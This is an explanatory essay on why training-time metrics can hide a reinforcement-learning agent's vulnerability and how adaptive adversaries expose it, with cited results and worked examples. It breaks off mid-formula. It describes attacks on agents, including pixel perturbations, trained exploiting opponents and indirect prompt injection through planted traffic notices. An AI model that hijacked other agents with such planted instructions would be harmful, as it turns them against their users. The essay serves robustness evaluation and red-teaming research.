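# Why training-time metrics can hide an agent's vulnerability, and how adaptive evaluation exposes it

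## What it means for an agent to be vulnerable

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Such agents play Go and poker, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars. Developers now also use language models to build agents that read documents and operate software for users. While an agent trains, its developers watch a few numbers, typically the average reward or the share of games won. These training-time metrics measure how well the agent performs under its training conditions. An agent can score very well on all of them and still lose badly to an adversary that somebody later trains specifically to beat it.

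The severity of such a loss depends on what the adversary could do and what the agent would have earned without the adversary. A definition of vulnerability must include both.

### A car, its policy and its adversary

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the example of a self-driving car in a simulator. The simulator's state at any moment is the positions and speeds of all the vehicles on the road. The car gets only an observation of that state, through its cameras and other sensors. Its policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions such as braking or changing lanes, possibly with some randomness. After each action, the simulator moves to a new state and gives the car a reward, for example a point for each second of safe progress and a large penalty for a crash.

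One such step, recorded as state, action, reward and next state, is a transition. A whole trip is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. (Schott and colleagues discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.) Because the return varies with the traffic on each trip, the useful quantity is the average return over many trips, J(π).

An adversary, ν, is any procedure meant to make the car fail. It can be as simple as putting a sticker on a road sign or as complex as using a second neural network that earns reward whenever the car crashes. J(π, ν) is the car's average return when ν is active, calculated from the car's own reward regardless of what the adversary optimises.

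The threat model specifies what the adversary may see and change, and what resources it may use. For language models, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, distinguishes black-box access, where the attacker can only send queries and read responses, from grey-box access, where the attacker has some knowledge of the model, such as its architecture, and white-box access, where the attacker also has the parameters and training data. The threat model also limits queries, computation and time. For the car, it specifies whether the adversary has the network's weights or can only watch the car drive, how many trips it can watch, and by how many degrees it can alter the steering. If an attacker crashes the car by rewriting every camera frame, we learn little about whether stickers could crash it.

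### Where an adversary can act

An attack on a driving agent's observations changes its sensor readings but not the road itself. Schott and colleagues conclude that a false reading at one moment matters only if it changes what the car does at that moment. If the car would have braked anyway, the attack has no effect.

An attack on the environment's dynamics changes what the car's actions lead to. For example, the vehicle in the next lane might speed up halfway through a lane change, or a command to steer by an angle α might come out as α + ε. Even a single interference alters the next state, and through it the rest of the trip. Timing also matters, because if the adversary moves the surrounding vehicles after the car chooses an action but before the action takes effect, the car has chosen its action based on a situation that no longer exists. When the vehicles move after the action is complete,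 the car can see the new situation before it chooses again.

An agent can also be vulnerable to other players. Another driver, for example, can't access the car's sensors or change the physics, and has only the moves open to any driver. Formally, facing such a player differs little from facing changed dynamics. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) notes that once one player's policy is fixed, a two-player game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, with the fixed player as part of the environment. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an opponent limited to legal moves seems much weaker than somebody who can edit the simulator, yet can still win. Timbers and colleagues trained a Go agent in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, and its policy network beat two established Go programs in every game. They then trained an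 opponent that learned to beat the agent reliably. However, the exploit depended on how computer Go scores dead stones at the end of a game, and human players would have removed those stones and given the agent the win.

An attacker can also reach an agent through text. Suppose the car has a route planner built on a language model, and the planner reads traffic notices. Anyone who can post a notice can then write instructions for the planner to read. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, for attacks that insert malicious instructions into data an agent may take in, such as emails, websites or code repositories. Formally, a notice is an observation, but much of the mathematics of observation attacks assumes a small change to a genuine input, and a planted instruction need not be small by any measure.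 For this reason, Maloyan excludes prompt injection from a proven upper bound on the success of attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input.

### Vulnerability is the worst allowed drop

With a threat model in place, the vulnerability of a policy is the largest drop in return that any allowed adversary can cause:

V(π) = J(π) − min over ν of J(π, ν)

The minimum is taken over every adversary the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. If the adversary can choose to do nothing, V(π) cannot be negative. Adding adversaries to the threat model can raise V(π) but never lower it. The threat model still needs limits, because if the adversary can drop a wall in front of the car, every policy fails and V(π) no longer separates good policies from bad ones. Schott and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where an agent that must cope with an extremely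 large set of disturbances drifts towards a trivial policy that gives every action the same probability.

V(π) also means little without J(π). A car that crashes on leaving the garage has a vulnerability close to zero, because its performance can hardly get worse.

Nobody can try every adversary, so what can a finite number of attacks establish? Let ν′ be one particular adversary that the threat model allows. Its result cannot be below the minimum, so J(π, ν′) ≥ min over ν of J(π, ν). Subtracting each side from J(π) reverses the inequality:

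J(π) − J(π, ν′) ≤ V(π)

So the drop caused by any one adversary that the threat model allows can never exceed the vulnerability. If the car earns 100 points on an average trip and 80 when there are stickers on the signs, its vulnerability is at least 20. If a trained adversary brings the average down to 30, the vulnerability is at least 70. The sticker result is still correct, but it is a much lower bound. An adversary that nobody has built may bring the average down to 10. These bounds hold for true averages. Over a finite number of trips, luck can push a measured drop above V(π).

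A successful attack therefore proves that an agent has a weakness, but a failed one leaves open whether the agent is strong or the attack was poor. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) developed this point for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and remarked that the ideas extend to reinforcement learning. They call the gap between the true worst-case risk and the risk measured with a particular attack "obscurity". For one defence, which cleans an image before classifying it, accuracy fell from 75% under the original evaluation to 0% when they searched harder for damaging inputs. For another, which trains the classifier on attacked images, they could show only that accuracy under attack was below the original 47%. Putting an upper bound on vulnerability requires something other than attacks, such as a formal proof that no allowed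 input does more than a stated amount of harm.

### Best response and exploitability

In game theory, the best response to a policy π is the opponent's policy that does the most damage to it, which is the ν at which the minimum above occurs. A two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, also has a game value, v*, which is what a player can guarantee by optimal play. Exploitability is v* − J(π, best response), or how far a best response pushes the agent below the game value. Timbers and colleagues average this quantity over the two player positions, which makes no difference in a symmetric game.

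Exploitability and vulnerability have different baselines. Vulnerability starts from what the agent earns under ordinary conditions, exploitability from what optimal play would guarantee. If ordinary conditions mean games against the training opponent, and the threat model allows any opposing policy, then

V(π) = (J(π) − v*) + exploitability

An agent's surplus is what it wins from its training opponent beyond the value of the game. Against a best response, the agent loses this surplus, and its payoff falls below the value of the game by an amount equal to its exploitability.

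Neither exploitability nor vulnerability measures how good a player is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. The two are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time. The agent that resigns has zero vulnerability, because it already loses every game. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training it takes to find the exploit.

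Computing an exact best response means going through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues estimate that Go has roughly 10^170 decision points, so for large games researchers train an approximate best response instead. The amount it wins is again only a lower bound on what an exact best response would win.

### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock, paper, scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the game value is 0. An agent trained against an opponent that always plays rock earns +1 for paper, 0 for rock and −1 for scissors, so any learner that follows reward will shift towards paper until it plays nothing else. Its training score is then +1 per round, the highest possible, but it scores −1, the lowest possible, against an opponent that always plays scissors.

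Suppose an agent chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Whatever the opponent does, the agent wins a third of the rounds on average, loses a third and ties the rest, so its average score is 0 against every opponent.

Suppose the agent plays paper with probability p and splits the remainder equally between rock and scissors. It averages (3p − 1)/2 against rock and (1 − 3p)/2 against scissors, which is the same number with the sign reversed. When p is above 1/3, scissors is the best response, so the agent's exploitability is also (3p − 1)/2. As training pushes p from 1/3 towards 1, the score the developer sees and the agent's exploitability therefore rise together from 0 to 1, always equal to each other.

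| Agent | Score against rock (training) | Score against scissors | Vulnerability | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paper 60%, rock 20%, scissors 20% | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training metric ranks the fully exploitable agent highest and the unexploitable one lowest. It accurately measures how well each agent does against rock.

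The objection that nobody should train against a single opponent that never varies has some merit. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 programs from tournaments of the early 2000s, many of which try to predict the opponent's next move. Against these programs, always playing paper averages −613.5 points a match and random play averages 0, so the average alone exposes the weak policy in this case.

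Average return can hide a vulnerability even when the opponents are varied. The tournament program Phasenbott averaged 232 points a match, compared with 152 for Shofar, but it lost 112 points to its worst opponent, while Shofar lost only 17 to its own. Greenberg, which won the second tournament, did well on both measures, with the highest average (288) and a loss of fewer than four points to its worst opponent in the field. Random play is safe, but it never does better than tie on average, even against a program that always plays rock. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that a good agent needs both a high return and low exploitability.

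### Static and adaptive evaluation

A static evaluation tests an agent with attacks fixed before the agent existed or chosen without regard to it. An adaptive evaluation optimises the adversary against the agent under test. Suppose a static test suite for the paper-playing agent consists of one opponent that always plays rock and another that always plays paper. The agent scores +1 against the first and 0 against the second, so it never loses and passes the test. An adaptive adversary that tries each move in turn and keeps whichever scores best will find scissors within a few rounds.

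The tournament programs give an idea of how much even a considerably better static test can miss. Lanctot and colleagues first recorded the most that any of the 43 existing programs could win from each program, which averaged 316.1 points per match. They then trained eight learning adversaries against each program separately and took the best result, which averaged 420.3. The fixed opponents therefore won about 75% of what the trained ones did, and the trained figure is itself only a lower bound on what an opponent could win. It would be rash to expect a fixed set of attacks to do as well in a larger setting, because these programs were written by hand to exploit one another in a game with three moves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, treats the need for strong, adaptive attacks as the main difficulty in adversarial evaluation.

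Maloyan gives a general ordering of attack strategies by their success rate averaged over inputs. A fixed mixture of attacks succeeds at most as often as the best single attack in it, which succeeds at most as often as an adversary who picks the best attack for each input. If one attack crashes the car only in fog and another only in glare, and half of all trips have fog and the other half glare, then either attack alone succeeds on half the trips, while an adversary who checks the weather before choosing succeeds on all of them.

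Adaptation also makes luck a bigger problem, because trying many adversaries and reporting the agent's worst result favors adversaries that did well by chance. Uniformly random play has a true exploitability of zero, but Lanctot and colleagues list it at 9.31 points per match in their table of baseline agents. They attribute this to taking a maximum over noisy estimates and to deterministic random-number generators. A single 1,000-round match of random play has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so an error of this size is not surprising. The usual remedy is to select the adversary on one set of episodes and measure the agent's losses to it on new ones.

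An adaptive search does not guarantee a strong attack. It can get stuck and do less damage than a good fixed attack, in which case the fixed attack gives the better lower bound on the agent's vulnerability. If the agent keeps changing after the adversary stops learning, the adversary becomes a static test of every later version unless it retrains on recent transitions.

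## What training-time metrics measure and what they leave out

A training-time metric usually averages an agent's performance over the situations it encountered during measurement. Vulnerability depends on how the agent performs against the worst adversary in the threat model, which may create situations that never came up in training. How much vulnerability a good score can miss depends on which metric the developers computed.

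### Return without an attack

Almost every developer watches J(π), the average return with no adversary present. A high value over enough episodes is strong evidence that the agent can do the task under the conditions of those episodes, but it doesn't limit how badly the agent can perform when somebody interferes.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21. Without interference, the agent scored 21 in every test game. They then let an attacker with full access to the agent's network change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, about the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The agent scored −21 in every game.

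The metric also doesn't help to choose between agents that have all reached the maximum. On a pole-balancing task, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary agent, an agent whose observations they attacked at every training step, and two versions of their own method. Without attacks, all four scored 1000 in every test episode. Under the strongest of five attacks on their observations, the ordinary agent averaged 92, the agent attacked during training averaged 82, and the two versions of the new method averaged 423 and 1000. Each figure comes from the median agent of 11 training runs, so the low scores don't reflect one unlucky run.

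A low return is more informative, because it can show that an agent's score barely drops under attack only because it was already low. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker with attacks on half of its training steps. It scored −11 without an attack and −11.55 under the strongest attack, the smallest drop they measured on that robot. An ordinary agent scores about 4,600 on the same task.

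### Average return under changed physics

A simulator never gets friction and mass exactly right, so developers who want to move a controller onto a real robot often test it over a range of both. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this during training in *UACER*, which introduces a method of the same name for training a simulated robot together with an adversary that pushes on its body. Every five rounds, they remove the adversary, run the robot under a preset range of physical properties such as mass and friction, and average the return over all the settings. They call this average the robustness metric. After training, they instead freeze the agent, train a dedicated adversary against it, and record the agent's return against that adversary. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both tests on a later method, RACER, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic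 Consistency Regularization*.

A good average over the sweep shows that the agent copes, on the whole, with physics that differ from the simulator's by a constant amount within the chosen range. But suppose a robot is tested at ten friction settings. It earns 900 points at nine of them and falls over immediately at the tenth, scoring zero. Its average is 810, the same as a robot that earns 810 at every setting. An attacker who can produce the tenth setting, for example by spilling oil on the floor, can make the first robot fall, but the average doesn't show this.

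In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found such a case with Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained an agent with domain randomization, which draws new physical properties for each training episode, and varied friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value. The agent averaged 3,864 points over this range, while an agent trained without any variation averaged 5,659. Scores at each friction setting showed that the first agent had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of the other settings. When friction ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization produced the most robust agent of those compared. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the failure on the lower range partly to optimisation difficulties.

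The low average was a warning sign here because a better agent was available for comparison, but only the breakdown showed where the weakness was. Averaging over just the worst few settings (the tail average, or CVaR) would make such a weakness harder to miss.

Even a full breakdown leaves out adversaries that react to the agent. Friction stays the same for the whole episode, whereas an adversary can wait until the robot has one foot off the ground and then push. Still, the RACER results suggest that a trained adversary is not always a harsher test than a sweep of physics settings. Agents trained with QARL, the earlier method that UACER and RACER both build on, averaged 498 points at pole balancing against an adversary trained on the frozen agent and 295 in what appears to be the physics sweep. On a walking task, the corresponding averages were 254 and 214.

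A likely reason is that the adversary can apply only limited forces to particular parts of the body, and these may not reproduce the effect of a large change in mass. An ordinary agent under no attack also averaged 498 at pole balancing, so the adversary seems not to have harmed the QARL agents there. As with any failed attack, the agents may be robust or the adversary may have learned badly. The sweep and the trained adversary belong to different threat models, so a good result under one does not limit how much damage is possible under the other.

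### The smoothness loss

Other metrics are meant to measure robustness directly. If small errors in a robot's sensor readings never change its actions much, an attacker who can cause only small errors has little influence over the robot. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a loss, a number that training is designed to reduce.

For each true state s, let B(s) be the set of false readings ŝ that the attacker may show the agent. In their experiments B(s) is a small box-shaped ball around s, in which each sensor value may be off by at most ε. The loss takes the worst reading in each ball and adds up the results over the states the agent has visited:

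L(π) = Σ over visited s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) ]

Here π(·|s) is the probability distribution over actions when the agent reads s. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. A policy for a robot often draws its joint commands from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and a covariance C that is the same in every state. The loss then becomes

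L(π) = ½ Σ over visited s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) ]

For a robot with a single joint, each term is half the square of the shift in the intended command, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the agent's own random variation. Training minimises L(π) along with the usual objective. Finding the exact maximum is hard, so Zhang and colleagues either search for a bad reading, which may miss the worst one, or calculate an upper bound on the maximum.

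A loss near zero means that, in the visited states, no false reading within the ball changes the agent's choice of action much. The upper bound proves this, while the search only estimates it. An agent that ignores its sensors gets a loss of zero, so a low loss means little unless the return is also high.

How much return can an agent with a small loss still lose? Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that uses the total variation distance D_TV, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, then starting from any state

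drop in return ≤ 2 R_max [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common choice and the one used for UACER, the coefficient of the maximum is 19,802 R_max. But the discounted return lies between −100 R_max and +100 R_max, so it can't drop by more than 200 R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if no allowed false reading shifts the action probabilities by more than about 1% in any state.

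The large factor reflects how damage builds up. The term γ/(1−γ)² equals the sum of t·γ^t over all steps t. One way to read this is that by step t the attacker has had t chances to push the agent off the path it would otherwise have taken, and each push can reduce reward at every later step.

Suppose a walking robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, for up to 500 steps, and a false reading adds a 1% chance at each step that the robot takes an action that makes it fall. The change looks almost harmless at any single step, but the chance of staying upright for the whole episode is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the average return falls from 500 to about 99.

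A limit on how much the action can change also doesn't account for the consequences of that change. A large change to the action of a walker's raised leg may do no harm, while a much smaller change to the leg carrying its weight may topple it. Zhang and colleagues built two attacks that show the difference. The first searches at each step for the false reading that changes the action most. The size of that change is the quantity inside the smoothness loss. The second uses the frozen agent's own transitions to learn how much return tends to follow each action, then searches for the reading that triggers an action with bad long-run results. Both may shift the walker's normalised readings by at most 0.05.

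| Attack on the walker's readings | Return of ordinary agent | Return of agent trained with the smoothness loss (search version) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,620 | 4,912 |
| Largest change in action | 4,469 | 4,756 |
| Worst learned long-run value | 914 | 2,606 |
| Both combined | 927 | 2,468 |

An attack that made the largest changes to the ordinary agent's actions reduced its return by about 3%, while one that chose changes for their long-run effect reduced it by 80%. The gap was much smaller on a simulated humanoid, where the two attacks reduced an ordinary agent's return from 5,271 to 1,140 and 1,036 respectively.

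Training with the smoothness loss raised the walker's worst result from 914 to 2,468. The improved agent's return still fell by half under the combined attack, but by only 3% under the attack that the loss is designed to counter.

The proof also requires the maximum over every possible state, but training can only sum the loss over states the agent visits. A successful attack may take the agent to a state it has never visited, where training never computed the loss. And since B(s) contains only false readings, a small loss is not evidence that the agent can withstand physical pushes or hostile players.

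### Unsafe inputs that move while the score stands still

When the return stops rising, developers often conclude that the agent has largely settled. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) examines what a flat return curve can hide. Much of the work uses a small grid on which an agent has to reach a target without stepping onto an obstacle. The agent receives its own coordinates with some random noise, the target's coordinates, and four sensor readings that indicate whether there is an obstacle on each side. The safety rule is simply that the agent must not move in a direction where a sensor reports an obstacle.

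Corsi and colleagues tested 25 trained agents for about 120,000 actions each and recorded no collisions. They then used formal verification, which calculates what a network can output over whole regions of inputs, to look for inputs at which the agents would break the rule. They found such unsafe inputs for every random seed, making up between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input space. An even sample of 120,000 points from that space would contain at least 60 of them on average, so the agents' ordinary play evidently sampled the space very unevenly. When Corsi and colleagues started the agents close to the unsafe inputs, collision rates rose from zero to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

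Corsi and colleagues also compared snapshots from the last 60 updates of training, when the agents' measured performance hardly differed, and mapped the unsafe inputs onto the grid. In their published example, the densest patch of unsafe inputs at update 440 was near the lower left corner. By update 500, its density had fallen by more than half and the density in a cell near the upper right had risen about elevenfold, but the return did not reflect this shift. The evidence is qualitative because it consists of maps of one small grid, and they do not measure how quickly such regions move in general.

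Agents from different training runs can fail on different inputs even when they perform about equally well in ordinary tests. Corsi and colleagues tested five trained controllers for a wheeled robot that steers by laser distance readings. The controllers collided in only 1% to 2% of ordinary tests, but in 17% to 23% of tests near their own unsafe inputs. When the researchers started the other four controllers near one controller's unsafe inputs, those four collided 1% to 3% of the time, about their ordinary rate.

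This limits what a developer can learn about a new version from old failures. If the inputs that broke last week's checkpoint don't break today's, the weakness may be gone or may have moved to other inputs. Training the agent specifically on those old inputs doesn't remove the doubt, and Corsi and colleagues warn that such repairs may only move the unsafe region elsewhere.

The size of the network can affect how many inputs are unsafe without showing up in the score. Among agents that had passed the same performance threshold, the unsafe share of inputs in the grid task rose from 0.09% with two layers of 32 neurons to 0.20% with six layers of 256. In the navigation task, it rose from 1.7% to 4.6%.

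### Curves recorded during an attack

A developer who doesn't trust the learning curve might instead attack the model and track how the attack progresses. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tried this with image classifiers. The attack changes an image over 20 small steps, each meant to increase the classifier's loss, while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. Plotting the loss against the number of steps gives an optimisation curve, and one might hope that this curve rises more slowly for a more robust model.

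Durgule trained one classifier on images attacked with ε = 0.1 and another on images attacked with ε = 0.2. Their average loss curves were almost the same, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. But under attacks with ε = 0.2, the first classifier was only 8% accurate, while the second was 68% accurate.

Durgule recorded the curves with ε = 0.1, which helps explain the contrast. Against attacks of that size, the two classifiers are about equally robust, with 73% and 75% accuracy, so their curves should look similar. The experiment still shows that a curve recorded under a weak attack can fail to show a collapse under a stronger one. A diagnostic for an agent therefore has to use attacks as strong as the threat model allows.

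The direction of the attack is an even less reliable guide. Durgule measured how closely successive steps pointed the same way, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the classifier trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained with ε = 0.2, although the two had nearly equal accuracy under the attack. All these results come from one small network and one set of clothing images, so they are more useful as a counterexample than as a general law.

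### Scores against a co-trained opponent

In co-training, an adversary learns alongside the agent, and developers can plot how well the agent does against it. This would be an excellent metric if the adversary always played a best response to the agent, but an adversary that is still learning may fall far short of that.

The curve also mixes two kinds of change. Write π₁ and ν₁ for the agent and adversary at one point in training, and π₂ and ν₂ for the pair at a later point. Then

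J(π₂, ν₂) − J(π₁, ν₁) = [ J(π₂, ν₁) − J(π₁, ν₁) ] + [ J(π₂, ν₂) − J(π₂, ν₁) ]

The first bracket is the agent's gain against an unchanged adversary, and the second is the effect of the change in the adversary. The training curve shows only their sum.

Suppose that the attack success rate, meaning here the share of episodes in which the adversary makes a robot fall, drops from 40% to 10%. The developers saved both versions of each player and now run all four pairings. In this invented example they get the following rates:

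| | Early adversary | Late adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 40% | 12% |
| Late agent | 38% | 10% |

The agent has barely improved, while the adversary has become much worse, perhaps because it got stuck on a kind of push that no longer works. If the 12% and the 38% were swapped, the same fall from 40% to 10% would come almost entirely from the agent's improvement. For language-model agents, a running count of successful prompt injections can also mislead, since it can grow simply because the attacker keeps trying.

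Vinitsky and colleagues warn that, in their own training runs, an agent may earn a large return only because its adversary is weak, or a small return because the agent itself is weak, even if the adversary is not strong. They therefore chose their training settings by performance on separate validation tasks.

Developers sometimes weaken the adversary on purpose. RACER discourages it from attacking hard when the robot is already close to falling, because Wu and colleagues expect the robot to learn little from a long series of unavoidable falls. This may well be good for training, but a score against a weakened adversary would overstate how well the robot does against a full-strength one, which makes the separate tests after training even more necessary.

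An agent that overfits to its adversary can score highly even if the adversary isn't weak. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary has settled on north wind, the robot can learn to lean north at every step and walk well. It then has no defence against an equally strong south wind, which the threat model also allowed.

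To check for this, they ran a seed-swap test. They repeated the same training with different random seeds, and each run produced an agent and its own adversary. They then tested every agent against the adversaries from the other runs, with 20 trials per pairing. In these experiments the adversary adds a smaller command to the robot's, so every swapped adversary was within the original threat model.

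The agents trained with a single adversary earned high returns against it, and a developer would have reported those returns at the end of training. The agents did very badly against adversaries from any other seed. Exposing this weakness required no new training or stronger attack, only an opponent that had learned something different. Go-playing agents that train against one adversary after another can have much the same problem with new ones.

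Agents that trained against three adversaries at once still performed well after the swap. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that those adversaries could simply have been weaker, but they point to separate tests with altered friction, where training against three adversaries also gave better results than training against one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average return in these tests was 1,598 with three training adversaries and 913 with one.

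The number of adversaries is still a poor measure of how many kinds of attack an agent has faced. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting weights and random variation in training to make their adversaries different, and nothing in the objective kept them different. If they all converge on north wind, the robot effectively faces one opponent again. Adding adversaries also leaves less training for each. On Hopper, robustness rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined, possibly because the agent was learning to exploit opponents that had trained too little.

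A stable win rate can also mislead developers into stopping co-training too early, because it doesn't show that neither side can improve. The agent that always plays paper has a stable win rate against an adversary stuck on rock, but it would lose every game to one that played scissors.

The UACER experiments allow a rough check on real training runs. Wu and colleagues measured instability as the average percentage drop in the robustness metric from one physics sweep to the next. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, the steadiest of the five co-training methods was CAT, which strengthens the adversary on a fixed schedule. Its average drop was 5.4%, but it had the lowest return of the five against a dedicated adversary, 193. QARL was the least steady, with an average drop of 8.7%, and had the second-highest return, 293. This suggests that a steady curve can't replace an attack on the finished agent.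 It doesn't suggest that instability is beneficial, since UACER was both the steadiest and the strongest method on the other three tasks.

### Where these metrics are useful

An unfavourable result is often enough to reject an agent. If the agent does badly over enough episodes against even one adversary that the threat model allows, the developer does not need to search for a stronger one.

The metrics are also useful for debugging. On one pole-swinging task, Wu and colleagues report that the return of a co-training method called MixedNE-LD stayed close to zero throughout training. Its final score against a dedicated adversary was also zero, but the learning curve had already shown that the agent never learned the task. A sudden rise in return can deserve as much attention as a fall. If the adversary's loss or the size of its pushes changed at the same moment, the fault may be in the adversary.

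Fixed tests are useful for regression checks, which look for things a new version of an agent does worse than the old one. The physics sweep uses the same settings every time, so a drop between versions comes from the agent or from chance, and running more episodes can rule out chance. The same is true of saved adversaries. Recording results for each setting and each adversary, along with the average, shows what got worse.

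Training-time metrics can also help developers choose which checkpoints to put through a test that takes more compute, as long as they don't shortlist too few. On the validation tasks for Hopper, the agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained against one adversary averaged 1,094 points, slightly less than the 1,182 points averaged by agents trained without one. On the held-out tasks, the agents trained against one adversary averaged 913 points and those trained without one averaged 472. Keeping only the agents with the higher validation score would therefore have discarded the ones that scored almost twice as high on the held-out tasks. Because unsafe regions can move within a few dozen updates, the adversary in the later test has to train against the exact checkpoint that the developers intend to use.

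## How an adversary retrains on recent transitions

Developers can keep a test adaptive as the agent changes by retraining the adversary on a record of the agent's recent behavior. The retraining loop is short, but its results depend heavily on how much old data the adversary learns from and how often it trains.

### The loop

Suppose the agent is a walking robot and the threat model lets the adversary push it. One round of retraining goes like this:

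1. Let the adversary push the current version of the robot for a set number of steps.
2. Store each step as a transition, with the push recorded as the action.
3. Keep the latest W transitions and delete the rest. W is the length of the retraining window.
4. Reverse the sign of each stored reward, so that whatever costs the robot a point earns the adversary a point, and update the adversary on samples from the store.
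5. Pause all learning and measure the robot's average return against the updated adversary in new episodes.
6. If the robot is still in training, let it learn for a while. Then return to step 1.

With the sign reversed, the adversary's return is −J(π, ν), so maximising it means searching for the minimum in the definition of vulnerability. Researchers sometimes use a slightly different reward, which affects what the adversary learns to do. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, rewarded their adversaries with the difference between the two players' rewards. In Sumo Ants, a wrestling match between simulated four-legged robots, an ordinary opponent won 39% of 1,000 games against the agent and drew 17%. An adversary trained against the same agent won 3% and drew 77%, because it had learned to play for draws. Developers should decide before training starts whether a draw counts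 as a failure for the agent, since that determines which opponent is the stronger attacker.

A stored transition records how the robot responded to a particular push in a particular state. If the robot's policy changes, the same push may have a different result, and the old transition is then misleading even though the simulator's physics haven't changed.

### A frozen agent

If the developers freeze the agent, this problem disappears. Old transitions remain accurate, so the adversary can keep as many as memory allows. (Some learning algorithms can only use data from the adversary's own current policy, and with those the window has to be short anyway.)

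With more training, the adversary should approach a best response. In a small game, an exact algorithm that tries every action often enough will reach one. A neural network may stop improving well before that, and its learning curve can look just as flat as if it had reached one.

In Kick And Defend, a simulated contest between a kicker and a goalkeeper, an ordinary opponent won 28% of games against the frozen agent. Against the same agent, adversaries trained with two earlier methods won 48% and 80%, and one trained with the method of Bui and colleagues won 89%. Anyone who tested the agent only against the adversary that won 48% would have badly underestimated its vulnerability.

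The new method uses the same kind of data, recorded games, to train a second network, the imitator, to predict the agent's next action. The adversary receives this prediction along with the state. In Sumo Humans, a match between two humanoid robots, the adversary with the imitator won 72% of its games, compared with 36% for the better of the two earlier methods. In You Shall Not Pass, where one robot tries to get past another, it won 67%, about the same as the 68% for that earlier method.

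### A coin that changes sides

When an agent keeps learning, its adversary has to exploit a policy that keeps changing. A simple game shows the effect. At each step the agent picks heads or tails, and the adversary wins if it guesses the side. An agent that picks at random with equal probability can't lose more than half the rounds on average, whatever the adversary does.

Suppose that the agent starts with a 70% chance of picking heads, and that this chance falls evenly to 30% over 1,000 steps. Each adversary guesses whichever side was more common in the data it learned from. At step 1,000, their chances are as follows:

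| Data the adversary learned from | Chance that it guesses heads | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps only, then frozen | Almost 100% | 30% |
| All 1,000 steps | 50% | 50% |
| Last 100 steps | Almost 0% | 70% |
| Last 5 steps | 16% | 63% |

The frozen adversary learned to guess heads when heads was the right guess, and it still guesses heads. The adversary that uses the whole history has seen about 500 heads and 500 tails, so it might as well guess at random. A hundred steps earlier, it had still seen more heads than tails, and it won only about 38% of the time.

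The adversary that retrains on the last five steps has current data, but very little of it. The agent now picks tails 70% of the time, but heads will still be the majority in five picks 16% of the time. When that happens, the adversary guesses heads and wins only 30% of the time. Its overall win rate is 0.84 × 70% + 0.16 × 30%, or about 63%.

At the end of training, an adversary that guesses tails wins 70% of the time, the same rate as guessing heads at the start, so the agent's exploitability is 20 percentage points at both times. A developer who tracks only the frozen adversary, which still guesses heads, sees its win rate fall from 70% to 30% and may conclude that training has made the agent much more robust.

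Until step 500, the frozen adversary's win rate falls because the agent is becoming less exploitable. At step 500 the agent picks each side half the time, so nobody can exploit it. After that, the frozen adversary's win rate keeps falling even though the agent becomes exploitable again. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate (here, the share of correct guesses) will keep the one from step 1,000 and discard the only unexploitable one.

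### How long the window should be

The best window balances two errors. Suppose the adversary estimates the agent's current chance of heads from the share of heads in its window. The chance falls by 0.0004 per step, and the average pick in the window is about W/2 steps old, so near the end the estimate is too high by about 0.0002W. Random variation adds an error with a standard deviation of about √(0.21/W), where 0.21 is 0.30 × 0.70. The expected squared error is therefore roughly

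(0.0002W)² + 0.21/W

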